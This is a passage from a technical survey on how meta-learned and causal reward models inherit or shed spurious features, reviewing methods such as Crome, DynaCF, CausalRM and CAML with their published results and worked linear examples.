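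However, DomainBed also includes coloured digits, and there the two methods scored 52.0% and 51.5%. These averages cover several test conditions, so we can't compare them directly with the earlier 66.9%. One likely reason for the small difference is the choice of $\lambda$. Held-out data from the training tasks contain the same spurious correlation, so an engineer who chooses $\lambda$ by accuracy on those data would tend to choose a weak penalty. In the worked example, the engineer would tend to choose ordinary training, which has an average loss of 0.46. Choosing $\lambda$ well requires some data in which the correlation is different, and an engineer who has such data could simply train on them.

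Comparisons for reward models should therefore include ordinary training on all the tasks, tuned as thoroughly as the invariance method. An average over general benchmarks could also hide a large improvement on tasks where the suspect feature misleads, or show an improvement unrelated to spurious features.

### When preferences should differ

A deeper problem with requiring invariance is that people's preferences can legitimately differ between tasks. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the environments may change almost anything except the average effect of the causes on the target. This is reasonable for recognizing cows, which have the same shape in every country. It fails for two chatbot users if one likes long answers and the other likes short ones. Length affects how both users judge answers, but its best weight differs between them, so strict invariance would remove it from the reward.

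The damage depends on whether the method removes the feature or only sets its initial weight to zero. If the reward model can still measure length, adaptation can restore the weight. For example, if the weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.5, it reaches 0.98 after five comparisons in which a new user picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers. If $\Phi$ no longer records length and only the weights adapt, the model cannot learn this preference from any number of comparisons. It would lose the grasp on the door handle in the same way.

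*Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jiang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) keeps MAML's adaptation step and changes only the outer update. It penalises the variance between different tasks' gradients, which favours an initialisation that the tasks would change in similar ways. The paper tests this on image classification with five examples per class, after training on a general image collection. The penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 53.0% to 57.3% on new tasks drawn from a collection of bird pictures, and from 59.1% to 69.2% on scenes.

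Accuracy also rose from 60.9% to 67.2% when the new tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with spurious features, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure. The penalty also doesn't necessarily remove these features. In the first worked example, with MAML's inner step left out, the two tasks' gradients for the weight on slowness are −0.300 and −0.075 at the correct weights. The penalty is not zero there, so minimizing it need not lead to those weights. And if users have opposite preferences about length, their gradients should differ, because adaptation relies on that difference to fit each user.

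A more flexible approach is to share the features between tasks and let their weights vary. Wang and colleagues' MetaCRL does something close to this for MAML and similar methods. It learns a common set of factors, which are trained to be distinct from one another. A second network takes the average example from a task and sets how much that task uses each factor. Further terms in the loss favor solutions where each task uses few factors and the tasks don't all use the same ones. A reward model built this way could use the grasp for opening doors and ignore it for closing them.

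MetaCRL raised MAML's accuracy from 33.2% to 41.6% on miniImageNet with one example per class. On 300 tasks that Wang and colleagues selected for showing negative transfer, MetaCRL raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, while two competing additions to MAML changed it by 0.4 and −0.1 points. MetaCRL also reduced errors in predicting simple curves and the positions of objects, but none of these experiments involved preferences.

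MetaCRL's causal claim is less convincing. Wang and colleagues treat each task's support and query sets as different environments and argue that factors which work on both must be causal. But the two sets normally share the task's spurious correlations, as Cai and colleagues' sets do. MetaCRL may work because it stops tasks from interfering with one another, which would not remove a feature that misleads within every task.

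Letting weights vary also lets an engineer estimate how much each weight should change with new data. In the first worked example, the best weight on slowness has a mean of 1.30 across the two training tasks and a variance of about 0.80. An engineer could use these values as the prior for the next task. Suppose the new user is indifferent to slowness and the curvature of the loss is about 0.2 per comparison. By the earlier formula for a Gaussian prior, ten comparisons that vary slowness would leave $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.8)$, or 38%, of the inherited weight, reducing it to about 0.50. The weight on success has no variance across the training tasks, so it would stay at 1.10. Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that also learns the step sizes, could have a similar effect by taking larger steps for weights that vary.

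With only two training tasks, the estimated variance would be very uncertain. If slowness had agreed with preference in 90% of comparisons in both tasks, the estimated variance would be zero and the weight on slowness would stay at 2.20. So neither flexible weights nor strict invariance protects against a spurious feature that is common to all the training tasks.

The comparisons also may not show whether a varying weight reflects taste or coincidence. Best weights of 2.20 and 0.41 could mean that one group values slowness more than another, or that neither group values it and slow clips happen to be more successful in one task. Recording a trait such as people's expertise can help, because experts may have the same taste for jargon in every task, and an invariant reward could then keep it. Otherwise, the engineer needs comparisons between options that differ only in slowness.

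## Causal methods: separating causes of preference from correlates

If slow clips win equally often in every training task, invariance can't stop the reward model from rewarding slowness. Causal methods correct this with outside information, either a statement about what people care about or edited options that show what happens when only one attribute changes.

Two options that differ in one chosen attribute and, as far as possible, in nothing else form a counterfactual pair. In the linear example, meta-training left weights of (1, 1) on success and slowness, and ten new comparisons that varied only success did not change the weight on slowness. Suppose the engineer adds ten pairs that differ by one unit of slowness and labels each a tie. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

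$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is the average Bradley-Terry loss when people pick each option half the time. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal. With a step size of 0.5, the ten ties cut the weight on slowness from 1 to 0.28, while the ten success comparisons raise the weight on success to 1.94. The model now scores a success 1.39 higher than a failure that is 2 units slower. Without the ties, it still scored the success 0.06 lower than the failure.

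The hard part is getting such pairs, or the knowledge needed to construct them. The evidence below comes from ordinary reward models, mostly for text, not meta-trained ones.

### Crome: rewriting one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to make the pairs. Their method, Crome, assumes that quality depends on a few causal attributes of an answer and that everything else about the answer is spurious. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes. Starting from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 comparisons, it works as follows:

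1. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy.
2. Gemini rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, changing as little else as it can. The better version counts as the winner.
3. The engineer takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches an unrelated question to each pair. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair counts as a tie.
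4. An ordinary reward model, trained on the original comparisons, scores the new pairs. The engineer keeps only those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs with a winner and the tie loss above for the rest, with equal weight on each. Filtering tends to raise the share of mistakes, because a good reward model also disagrees with pairs that Gemini mislabelled, so it is important to verify the rewrites.

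The table shows the percent accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. reWordBench modifies the RewardBench items, for example by paraphrasing them or adding punctuation, and most of these changes should not affect which answer is better.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
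| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome does slightly worse on data like its training set and better on most other data. We would expect this pattern from a model that has stopped using a correlate of preference. But Crome's training data also contain Gemini's judgements about quality, and a model could do better on safety by learning from those.

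A test with a weaker rewriter suggests that the rewriter's knowledge matters. Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B and used a version of the reward model that reads both answers together. Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 percentage points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They interpret the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method adds something beyond the rewriter's knowledge. A more direct check would be to have Gemini judge the same number of ordinary answer pairs and train a reward model on those judgments.

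They also used the reward models to pick the best of several chatbot answers, which puts some optimisation pressure on the scores. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest. On harmful prompts, however, choosing from more answers made compliance more common with every reward model. Going from two answers to 32 answers raised compliance from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, and from 32.8% to 42.1% with ordinary training.

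### Why the ties matter

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version of Crome without ties, and it did worse than every version that had them. This may be because the rewrites themselves can teach the model to reward length. If clearer answers tend to be longer, Gemini lengthens an answer when it improves its clarity and shortens it when it worsens its clarity, so the longer answer wins both kinds of pair. General quirks of Gemini's style are less of a problem, because the rewritten answer wins one kind of pair and loses the other.

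Pairing two answers with an unrelated question keeps their difference in length but removes the reason to prefer either, so the pair becomes a tie. Training on this tie pushes a linear reward's weight on length towards zero. A neural network could instead learn to give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still favour length among relevant ones. Ties between relevant answers of different lengths would rule this out.

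One variant of Crome does use relevant answers. Gemini rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content but keep its own style, and the two count as a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the variant with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Matching the content exactly is difficult, so some of these ties are probably wrong.

Rewriting errors also affect attempts to measure what a reward model has learned. Reber and colleagues found that language models often change grammar or tone when asked to change something else. They therefore rewrite the answer a second time to reverse the requested change, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for cheerfulness and 0.4 for the tidier grammar that any rewrite brings. A cheerful rewrite of a gloomy answer scores 0.9 more than the original, which overstates the effect of cheerfulness. Rewriting it back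 to gloomy keeps the tidier grammar, so the two rewrites differ by the correct 0.5. This correction works only if both rewrites have the same side effects. If a rewrite for clarity also changes the answer's length, reversing it would change the length back, and the comparison would still include the effect of length.

The theory behind Crome excludes this problem by assuming perfect single-attribute edits and spurious attributes that don't change when a causal one does. Under these assumptions, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. Yet they say the ties are for cases such as length changing with clarity, which violates the second assumption.

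### DynaCF: using edits to find shortcuts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to change the surface of the winning answer, such as its formatting or stock phrases, while keeping its content. If the edit greatly changes the winner's score lead over the loser, the model is relying on the surface, and the comparison counts for less in training. The edited answers are used only for this test, not as training data.

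Let $m$ be the winner's lead in score before editing and $m_k$ its lead after edit $k$. With $K$ edits, the sensitivity of a comparison is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m - m_k| + \mu \cdot (\text{share of edits with } m_k < 0),$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. The comparison then gets the weight $\max(0.1,\, 1 - s)$ in the Bradley-Terry loss. If removing the headings cuts a lead of 1.5 to 1.2, the weight is 0.7. If it turns the lead into a deficit of 0.2, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

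Liu and colleagues compared DynaCF with ordinary training on the same preference data. On RM-Bench, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 72.2% to 74.2% for one with 8 billion. Most of the gain came from pairs where style favours the worse answer. On those pairs, the smaller model improved from 41.3% to 50.0% and the larger one from 49.8% to 54.4%, so both remained close to guessing. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller, and on RewardBench 2 the larger model improved by only 0.1 points.

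When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. They explain that a model without learned preferences has no shortcuts to detect. A meta-trained reward model starts with preferences from earlier tasks, so measuring its sensitivities before adaptation could be more useful. The measurement would check for inherited features, at least those the engineer knows how to edit.

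Using DynaCF to correct spurious features carried over from earlier tasks is less promising, because it changes how much each comparison counts but adds no evidence about a feature that never varies in the new comparisons.

The method can even suppress comparisons that would help correct the reward. In the linear example with weights of (1, 1), suppose a fast success beat a slow failure, with equal scores. Editing the winner to move as slowly as the loser raises its lead to 1. The formula ignores the direction of this change, so $s$ is 1 and the comparison gets the minimum weight. This matters less for text when the edits only remove surface features. If a plain answer beat a heavily formatted one, it has no formatting to remove, so the comparison keeps its full weight. For robot clips, counting only edits that reduce the winner's lead would avoid the problem.

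### CausalRM: splitting the representation

CausalRM, a method by Yang and colleagues, tries to separate causes from correlates inside the reward model instead of by editing answers. A language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers $h$. An encoder then maps $h$ to a causal part $z^c$ of 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ of 512. The reward model computes the reward from the causal part only.

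A second component, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. The encoder trains to make the adversary fail. In practice, the gradient from the adversary's loss changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the same update improves the adversary and removes the information it was using. With the published settings, the full objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, reward}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) - 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc}) + 0.001\,\big(L_{\text{rec}} + K_c + K_{nc}\big).$$

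$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's version of it. $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly a decoder reconstructs $h$ from the two parts together, which penalizes the encoder for discarding information. $K_c$ and $K_{nc}$ limit how much information each part can hold.

This objective separates features that predict preference from those that don't, so it does not distinguish causes from correlates. Slowness predicts preference in the training data, so the adversary penalises the encoder for storing it in $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction loss then favours storing it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward.

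Even so, CausalRM did well in a test with a planted correlate. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time. They then tested the models on pairs where the phrase was unrelated to quality. Ordinary training lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with models trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

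The objective doesn't fully explain this result. Removing the adversary lowered test accuracy from 70.6% to 67.3%, while removing both limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. Compression may therefore contribute more than the adversary, but it is unclear why compression would discard a short phrase that predicts preference so well.

Yang and colleagues also tested CausalRM on real counterfactual pairs, which they made by changing only the final answer in solutions to maths problems. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for an ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds more to a known cause of preference. Their evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, but they averaged over different answers at each length, and those answers may also have differed in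 other ways.

Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 83.0% to 85.6% for maths and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. Training took slightly longer, at 6.5 hours instead of 6.2 for the maths model.

### What theory guarantees about hidden factors

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered if there are several environments that change the spurious factors but not the causal ones, and if the learned representation looks the same in all of them. CausalRM's objective has no term for environments, so its training doesn't enforce these conditions. The proof therefore doesn't establish that CausalRM recovers the causal part.

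*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves two results about when the non-spurious factors can be recovered from data. In both, recovery means finding some reversible transformation of the factors, which keeps all their information and adds none.

One result applies when the engineer can observe a stand-in for the spurious factor, such as response length. It requires that the text determine all the hidden factors and that the probability of any event involving a spurious factor change with the stand-in. Two values of the stand-in are enough. But the result counts a factor as non-spurious only if it is statistically independent of the stand-in. If better answers tend to be longer, quality depends on length in the data and therefore counts as spurious. In the linear example, where success and slowness always rise together, using slowness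 as the stand-in would remove success.

The other result needs no stand-in, but it does need several people, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors. The method recovers the factors that all of them share. If one person's judgements depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, it keeps 3 and 4. The shared factors are exactly the non-spurious ones only if everyone responds to every non-spurious factor and no spurious factor influences everyone. People's weights must also vary in as many independent directions as there are factors, so 50 factors require at least 50 people.

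If each person counts as a task, the theorem assumes that no spurious feature is shared by every earlier task, but those shared features are the ones meta-training is most likely to store. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method could not tell such a feature from a true cause. The method would also discard personal tastes, since factors that only some people care about are outside the shared set.

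Their experiments cover only the case with a known stand-in. In one, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test varied the strength of that link. The lowest accuracy at any strength was 60% for their method and 31% for an ordinary reward model. A reward trained on both the spurious and non-spurious parts of their representation had a lowest accuracy of 55%, so most of the improvement came from the new representation and only five points came from dropping the spurious part. Dropping it also reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

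Real preference data can also lack the variation that any such method needs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of people, one judging answers for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They trained three reward models that received each person's aim as an input. One had a causal design, with an adversary meant to remove information about the type of prompt. When each group wrote only its own type of prompt, all three models scored just under 55% on tests that paired one group's aim with the other group's type of prompt. Once the training data included some of these pairings, the model with the adversary did best.

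### Who names the causes

Crome relies on Gemini to name the causes of preference. This is reasonable for general chatbot answers, where most people value accuracy. It is riskier for a single user, because a language model tends to list what people in general care about. If a new user likes long answers, length won't be on the list, and the pairs labeled as ties will train the reward model to ignore it.

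The list of causes can itself carry over a mistake from the earlier tasks. Tien and colleagues point out that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another. If an engineer lists a firm grasp as a cause of preference for opening doors, then reuses the list for closing them, the edited pairs would reward grasping in a task where it makes no difference. Adding more pairs would make the error worse. Crome's ties would not help, since the method treats grasping as a cause.

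Even a list of the correct features may be wrong about which direction of change improves a response. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, a summary should be more concise than creative writing. Shortening a story to make it more concise could therefore produce a worse story that is labeled as the better one.

Asking people for their reasons avoids some of this guesswork. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, each comparison comes with a short explanation, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the explanation into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. The reward model turns a robot clip into a vector $\phi$, and its reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. Training requires the part of $\phi$ that points along $\psi$ to explain the person's choice. That part contributes

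$$\frac{(\phi \cdot \psi)(\psi \cdot \theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}$$

to the reward. In the stricter version of the method, everything else about the two clips should contribute equally.

The researchers tested this on simulated tasks where the robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour in the training data for each task. After the researchers swapped the colours, a reward model trained on camera images from two tasks ranked 16.7% of the picking comparisons correctly when trained without reasons and 70.7% when trained with them. In a similar experiment without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still brought most of the benefit. The reasons were artificial and always correct, whereas real people may leave out or misreport what influenced them.

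### Tests on a new task

None of these methods has been tested by adapting a reward model to a new task where a known cause of preference no longer matters. Crome, DynaCF and CausalRM were all tested on unfamiliar benchmarks, but without further training on new comparisons. People's preferences may differ between those benchmarks and the training data, but the experiments don't separate the effect of that difference from the effects of changes in topic or style.

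The method that uses reasons comes closest. Its reward model was trained on three simulated tasks: pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. The new task was to pick up and place an object with no wall. Without any comparisons from the new task, the two versions of the method ranked 66.3% and 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on the same earlier tasks.

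The new task shares most of its causes of preference with the old ones, so this mainly tests whether those causes can be reused. One cause is gone because the robot no longer has a wall to avoid. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the reward still favoured a detour around the missing wall, but comparing the scores of a direct path and an equally successful detour would.

The formula above suggests that such errors are possible. A reason's influence on a new task depends on $\psi \cdot \theta$, which is how closely the reason's wording matches the task description, as measured by a fixed language model. "Keeps a firm grasp on the handle" may match "close the door" almost as well as "open the door". The reason would then keep much of its weight, whether or not people care about the grasp.

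### Causal methods inside meta-training

Counterfactual pairs would be most useful in the query sets. If each training task's query set included pairs of fast and slow clips labelled as ties, the outer update would penalise an initialisation that still favoured slow clips after adaptation.

Each task needs its own labels. A clip with a firm grasp should beat an edited version without one when the task is to open a door, but the two should tie when the task is to close it. Adaptation then has to set the weight on the grasp for each task, so both the support sets and the new task's comparisons would need to include pairs that vary the grasp. This makes it important to choose the new comparisons well.

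Generating enough edited pairs could be a problem. Crome initially generates about ten rewritten pairs for each original comparison. At that rate, Hejna and Sadigh's 1.5 million robot comparisons would need about 15 million edited pairs. A simulator could replay a movement at half speed, but slowing it down might also affect whether the robot keeps hold of an object, and then the pair would differ in success as well as speed.

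Splitting the representation into causal and non-causal parts has the same drawback as strict invariance if all tasks share one split, because a new user may care about a feature in the non-causal part. Letting the reward use both parts, with the non-causal weights starting at zero, would solve this. However, a few unrepresentative comparisons could then bring a spurious feature back. Relearning the split for each task would mean fitting hundreds of hidden factors to perhaps 100 comparisons.

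If each task counts as an environment, meta-training provides the several environments that Yang and colleagues' theorem requires. An adversary could then try to guess the task from the causal part, rather than preferences from the non-causal part. The theorem would still require the causal factors to have the same distribution in every task. If robots succeed more often at some tasks than at others, the encoder would have to remove information about success, much as DIAL can remove information about quality.

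## Choosing training tasks and comparisons that break the correlation

An engineer can also weaken an inherited feature by changing the reward model's training data. Before meta-training, the engineer can choose tasks in which the spurious feature stops predicting preference. During adaptation, they can ask people to compare pairs where the feature and the real cause of preference favour different options. The evidence on choosing tasks comes from classifiers, while the evidence on choosing comparisons includes results from ordinary reward models and one meta-trained system that real people used.

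### One training task or many

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that classifies a new image using labelled examples included in its input. The network adapts to a new task through these examples while its parameters stay fixed, whereas MAML adapts by taking gradient steps.

The researchers first trained the network on a single task, telling waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where most waterbirds appear in front of water. In each training sequence, 10% of the labelled examples in each class had the unusual background. Half of the query images did, so a network that relied on the background would do badly on them. The researchers also shuffled the numbers representing the images in a new way for each sequence, which stopped the network from memorising the task.

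A harder version of the dataset adds a strong signal for the background to every image. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Training | 16 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Many sequences, balanced queries | 75.9% | 90.2% |
| Many sequences, queries that keep the correlation | 46.2% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary classifier, these examples only | 1.9% | 75.7% |

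Sixteen examples include hardly any birds on the unusual background, so the network must have learned from its training sequences that the background doesn't matter. A reward model that has only a few comparisons needs similar help from earlier training.

However, this did not help with other spurious features. On new tasks without spurious features, the network trained on the original bird images scored 99.7% on pairs of bird species and 98.5% on amphibians and mammals. But on the harder version of its own dataset, it got every image with the usual background right and every image with the unusual one wrong. When the researchers asked it to classify the background instead, so that the type of bird became the spurious feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore these particular backgrounds rather than to work out which feature is spurious. A reward model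 trained this way could ignore something that people in a new task care about.

Harutyunyan and colleagues then built a varied set of tasks from a collection of nature photographs. Each training sequence took four steps:

1. Pick two of 191 categories of living things.
2. Pick up to 199 of the 768 numbers that represent each image. These become the spurious feature.
3. In 10% of each category's labelled examples, replace those numbers with ones from the other category.
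4. Do the same in half of the query images.

The spurious feature changes from one sequence to the next, so the network can't succeed by always ignoring the same one.

After four million sequences, the network reached 98.6% on altered images from 48 new categories. This test was easy, since a version whose queries kept the correlation reached 98.2% and an ordinary classifier reached 98.4%. The bird images were more informative. With 256 examples, the best version of the network had a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on the original images, and an ordinary classifier had 88.1%. On the harder version of the images, the network scored 2.3% and the classifier 65.4%. The network handled the added background signal only up to about 40% of the average size of an image's representation. Training on varied tasks therefore helped with new spurious features, as long as they were similar in form and strength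 to the ones in training.

### Support and query sets that differ

Meta-training usually fails to penalise a spurious feature because the support and query sets contain the same correlation. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, build the two sets so that they differ. A model that describes images in words first captions every training image, and the nouns and adjectives in the captions become candidate attributes. Each pairing of a class with an attribute then gets the score

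$$\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on the class with the attribute}}{\text{accuracy on the class without it}}\right|.$$

If a classifier recognises 90% of landbirds in images with grass and 60% in images without it, grass scores 0.38 for landbirds.

For each class, the method samples two attributes, favouring those with high scores. The support images have the first attribute but not the second, and the query images have the second but not the first. The model averages the features of each class's support images to get a class centre, then assigns each query image to the most similar centre. If the features mostly describe the background, the centre for landbirds on grass will be a poor match for a landbird over the ocean. This makes the query loss high, so the outer update penalises the shortcut.

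On the original bird images, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% with ordinary training to 85.7%. Changing how the classifier measures similarity raised it to 75.5%, adding meta-training on randomly built sets raised it to 78.7%, and choosing sets that differ in their attributes added the remaining 7 points. When every attribute had the same score, accuracy was still 85.1%, so making the sets differ mattered more than which attributes they differed in.

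The support and query sets differ, but the correlation doesn't always reverse between them. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the landbirds' background changes from land in the support set to water in the query set, while the waterbirds' background changes from grass to groups of people. The training and test classes are also the same, so the experiment doesn't measure adaptation to a new task.

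### What a reward version would need

In the linear example, suppose success and slowness always rise together in the support comparisons but conflict in half of the query comparisons. Then only initial weights of (2, 0) minimize the query loss.

Such query sets are harder to build for preferences than for images. Zheng and colleagues could sort images that already had labels, because a landbird's label doesn't depend on the background. A pair of robot clips has no label until someone compares them, and the existing comparisons may include few or no pairs in which the features conflict.

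It is safer to balance the pairs of clips people compare than to balance their answers. The engineer can choose pairs in which success and slowness conflict as often as they agree, and then keep whatever answers people give. Suppose people in one training task really do like slow movement, and pick the slower of two otherwise equal clips 73% of the time. Resampling the comparisons until slow clips win half the time would erase this preference.

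Slowness should matter in some training tasks and not in others, or the reward model may learn to ignore it everywhere, as the first network did with backgrounds. Each support set must then show whether slowness matters in its task. But if the two features favor different options in 10% of comparisons, about a third of support sets with ten comparisons will contain no such comparison.

Breaking the correlation is fairly easy for simulated robots, because an engineer could add recordings at different speeds to the ones Hejna and Sadigh used and label them with the same known reward functions. For a chatbot, the extra pairs would need new human judgements or reliable edits.

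### How much a conflicting comparison is worth

A comparison can help decide between two possible rewards only if they predict different answers. The table compares the correct weights, (2, 0), with the inherited weights, (1, 1). For each, it shows the predicted chance that the more successful option wins or, if the options are equally successful, that the slower one wins. The last column gives the average number of answers needed to shift the odds towards the correct weights by a factor of 20, assuming people choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

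| Difference between the options | Correct weights | Inherited weights | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful option is also slower | 88% | 88% | No number is enough |
| Only success differs | 88% | 73% | 45 |
| Only slowness differs | 50% | 73% | 25 |
| More successful option is faster | 88% | 50% | 9 |

A conflicting comparison is therefore worth about five in which only success varies. This is also why a larger dataset from the same source may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) traces reliance on a spurious feature to two properties of the data. The feature may differ on average between winners and losers, or it may be correlated with what people care about. Collecting more comparisons from the same source changes neither property.

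Moya and colleagues add ties between answers that differ only in spurious features, and ask which ties help most. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and its correction grows with the gap between the scores. For example, if the model has inherited a weight of 1 on slowness, a tie between clips that differ by 2 units of slowness corrects that weight 3.3 times as much as one between clips that differ by 1 unit. They prove that, in a simplified linear model, picking the ties with the largest gaps is the best rule on average among those that use only the gaps. In experiments that included language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

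They trained chatbots directly on preferences, without earlier tasks. But the rule could suit a meta-trained reward model, which already has scores when the new task begins. An engineer could use those scores to find the most useful ties before collecting any answers.

### Searching existing recordings

Chen and colleagues, who devised the glass-of-water example, tested whether choosing better questions would help an ordinary reward model avoid such errors. Their benchmark has six tasks in simulated grids. Calm water is the spurious feature in three of them, and in the other three the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not in the test.

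The IMPEC method builds a ranked list of recordings. It keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and picks the recording whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about them. A simulated person then compares that recording with a few already on the list until its place is clear. The order of the list implies further comparisons, so a full list of 30 recordings can supply up to 435 in total.

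In the simpler tasks, every method had a budget of 300 answers, and IMPEC used half of them on random pairs and half on ranking. The table gives the average true return over five runs.

| Task | Spurious feature | Random pairs | Most informative pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | Calm water | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
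| Lava, varying goal | Goal's usual position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | Key's usual colour | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | Door's usual position | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

IMPEC's averages are promising, but only the result for lava with a varying goal is statistically strong (p = 0.01). The p-values for the three water tasks are between 0.08 and 0.10. Choosing the most informative pairs without building a ranking was no better than random choice overall. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed in 2 runs and choosing pairs at random failed in 6. IMPEC failed in 4 runs when it picked recordings at random but still ranked them, and in 6 when it picked informative pairs without ranking them. These counts are small, but they suggest that the ranking mattered at least as much as the choice of recordings.

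Chen and colleagues also found that learning from random pairs needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 initial pairs. It is five times as many if all 300 of IMPEC's answers are counted.

The simulated person made few mistakes, and the method may be sensitive to them. If one wrong answer puts the best recording in the middle of a list of 30, about 15 of the implied comparisons will be wrong. The method also can't collect preferences about behaviour that no recording shows.

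### Using the new answers as a test

Even well-chosen data can have little effect if the model learns from it in the usual way. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, say this is because a small new batch has little weight beside a large old dataset, and because a large network can memorise the new examples without changing how it handles other examples.

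Their method, CAML, uses each new batch as a query set. If $D$ is the old data and $N$ the new batch, the first round minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D) + \mathcal{L}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta; D);\, N\big).$$

The second term is low only if the model does well on the new batch after a training step on the old data. Later rounds add a similar term for each batch, with the inner step taken on the previous round's whole objective.

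Chew and Wang started with 4,500 labelled examples and added five batches of 100. The table gives accuracy on images that combine a digit with an object and break the correlation. The second column shows how many of the chosen examples broke the correlation.

| How the model chose examples | Share breaking the correlation | Added to the old data | CAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.6% | 25.4% | 29.1% |
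| Least confident predictions | 35.8% | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Best coverage of the data | 54.4% | 41.0% | 68.8% |
| Uncertain and varied | 30.0% | 40.5% | 54.9% |

The second column is consistent with *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022). According to Chew and Wang, that paper found that models choosing examples by their own uncertainty tend to pick ones where the real and spurious features disagree. But finding these examples wasn't always enough. On a collection of online comments, accuracy was between 39% and 41% for all four selection methods when the new examples were added to the old data. With CAML, it was 49.2% for random selection and between 58.0% and 63.1% for the other three methods.

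Part of the gain may come from giving the new examples more weight. Each batch of 100 counts as much in CAML's objective as the original 4,500 examples, whereas the first batch would make up about 2% of the combined dataset. In the linear example, the inner step on old comparisons changes both model weights equally and doesn't affect the score difference on a conflicting pair, so CAML's only benefit would be the extra emphasis on new examples. The inner step may matter more in a large network, but comparing CAML with simply adding the examples doesn't separate the inner step's effect from that of the extra emphasis.

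Hejna and Sadigh's reward model adapts only to answers about the new task, so giving too little weight to new data is less of a problem for it, but memorisation could still be one. A reward version of CAML could adapt to the earlier answers and then be tested on the latest batch. But with ten answers in a batch, one mistaken answer would make up a tenth of the test.

### Questions people can't answer

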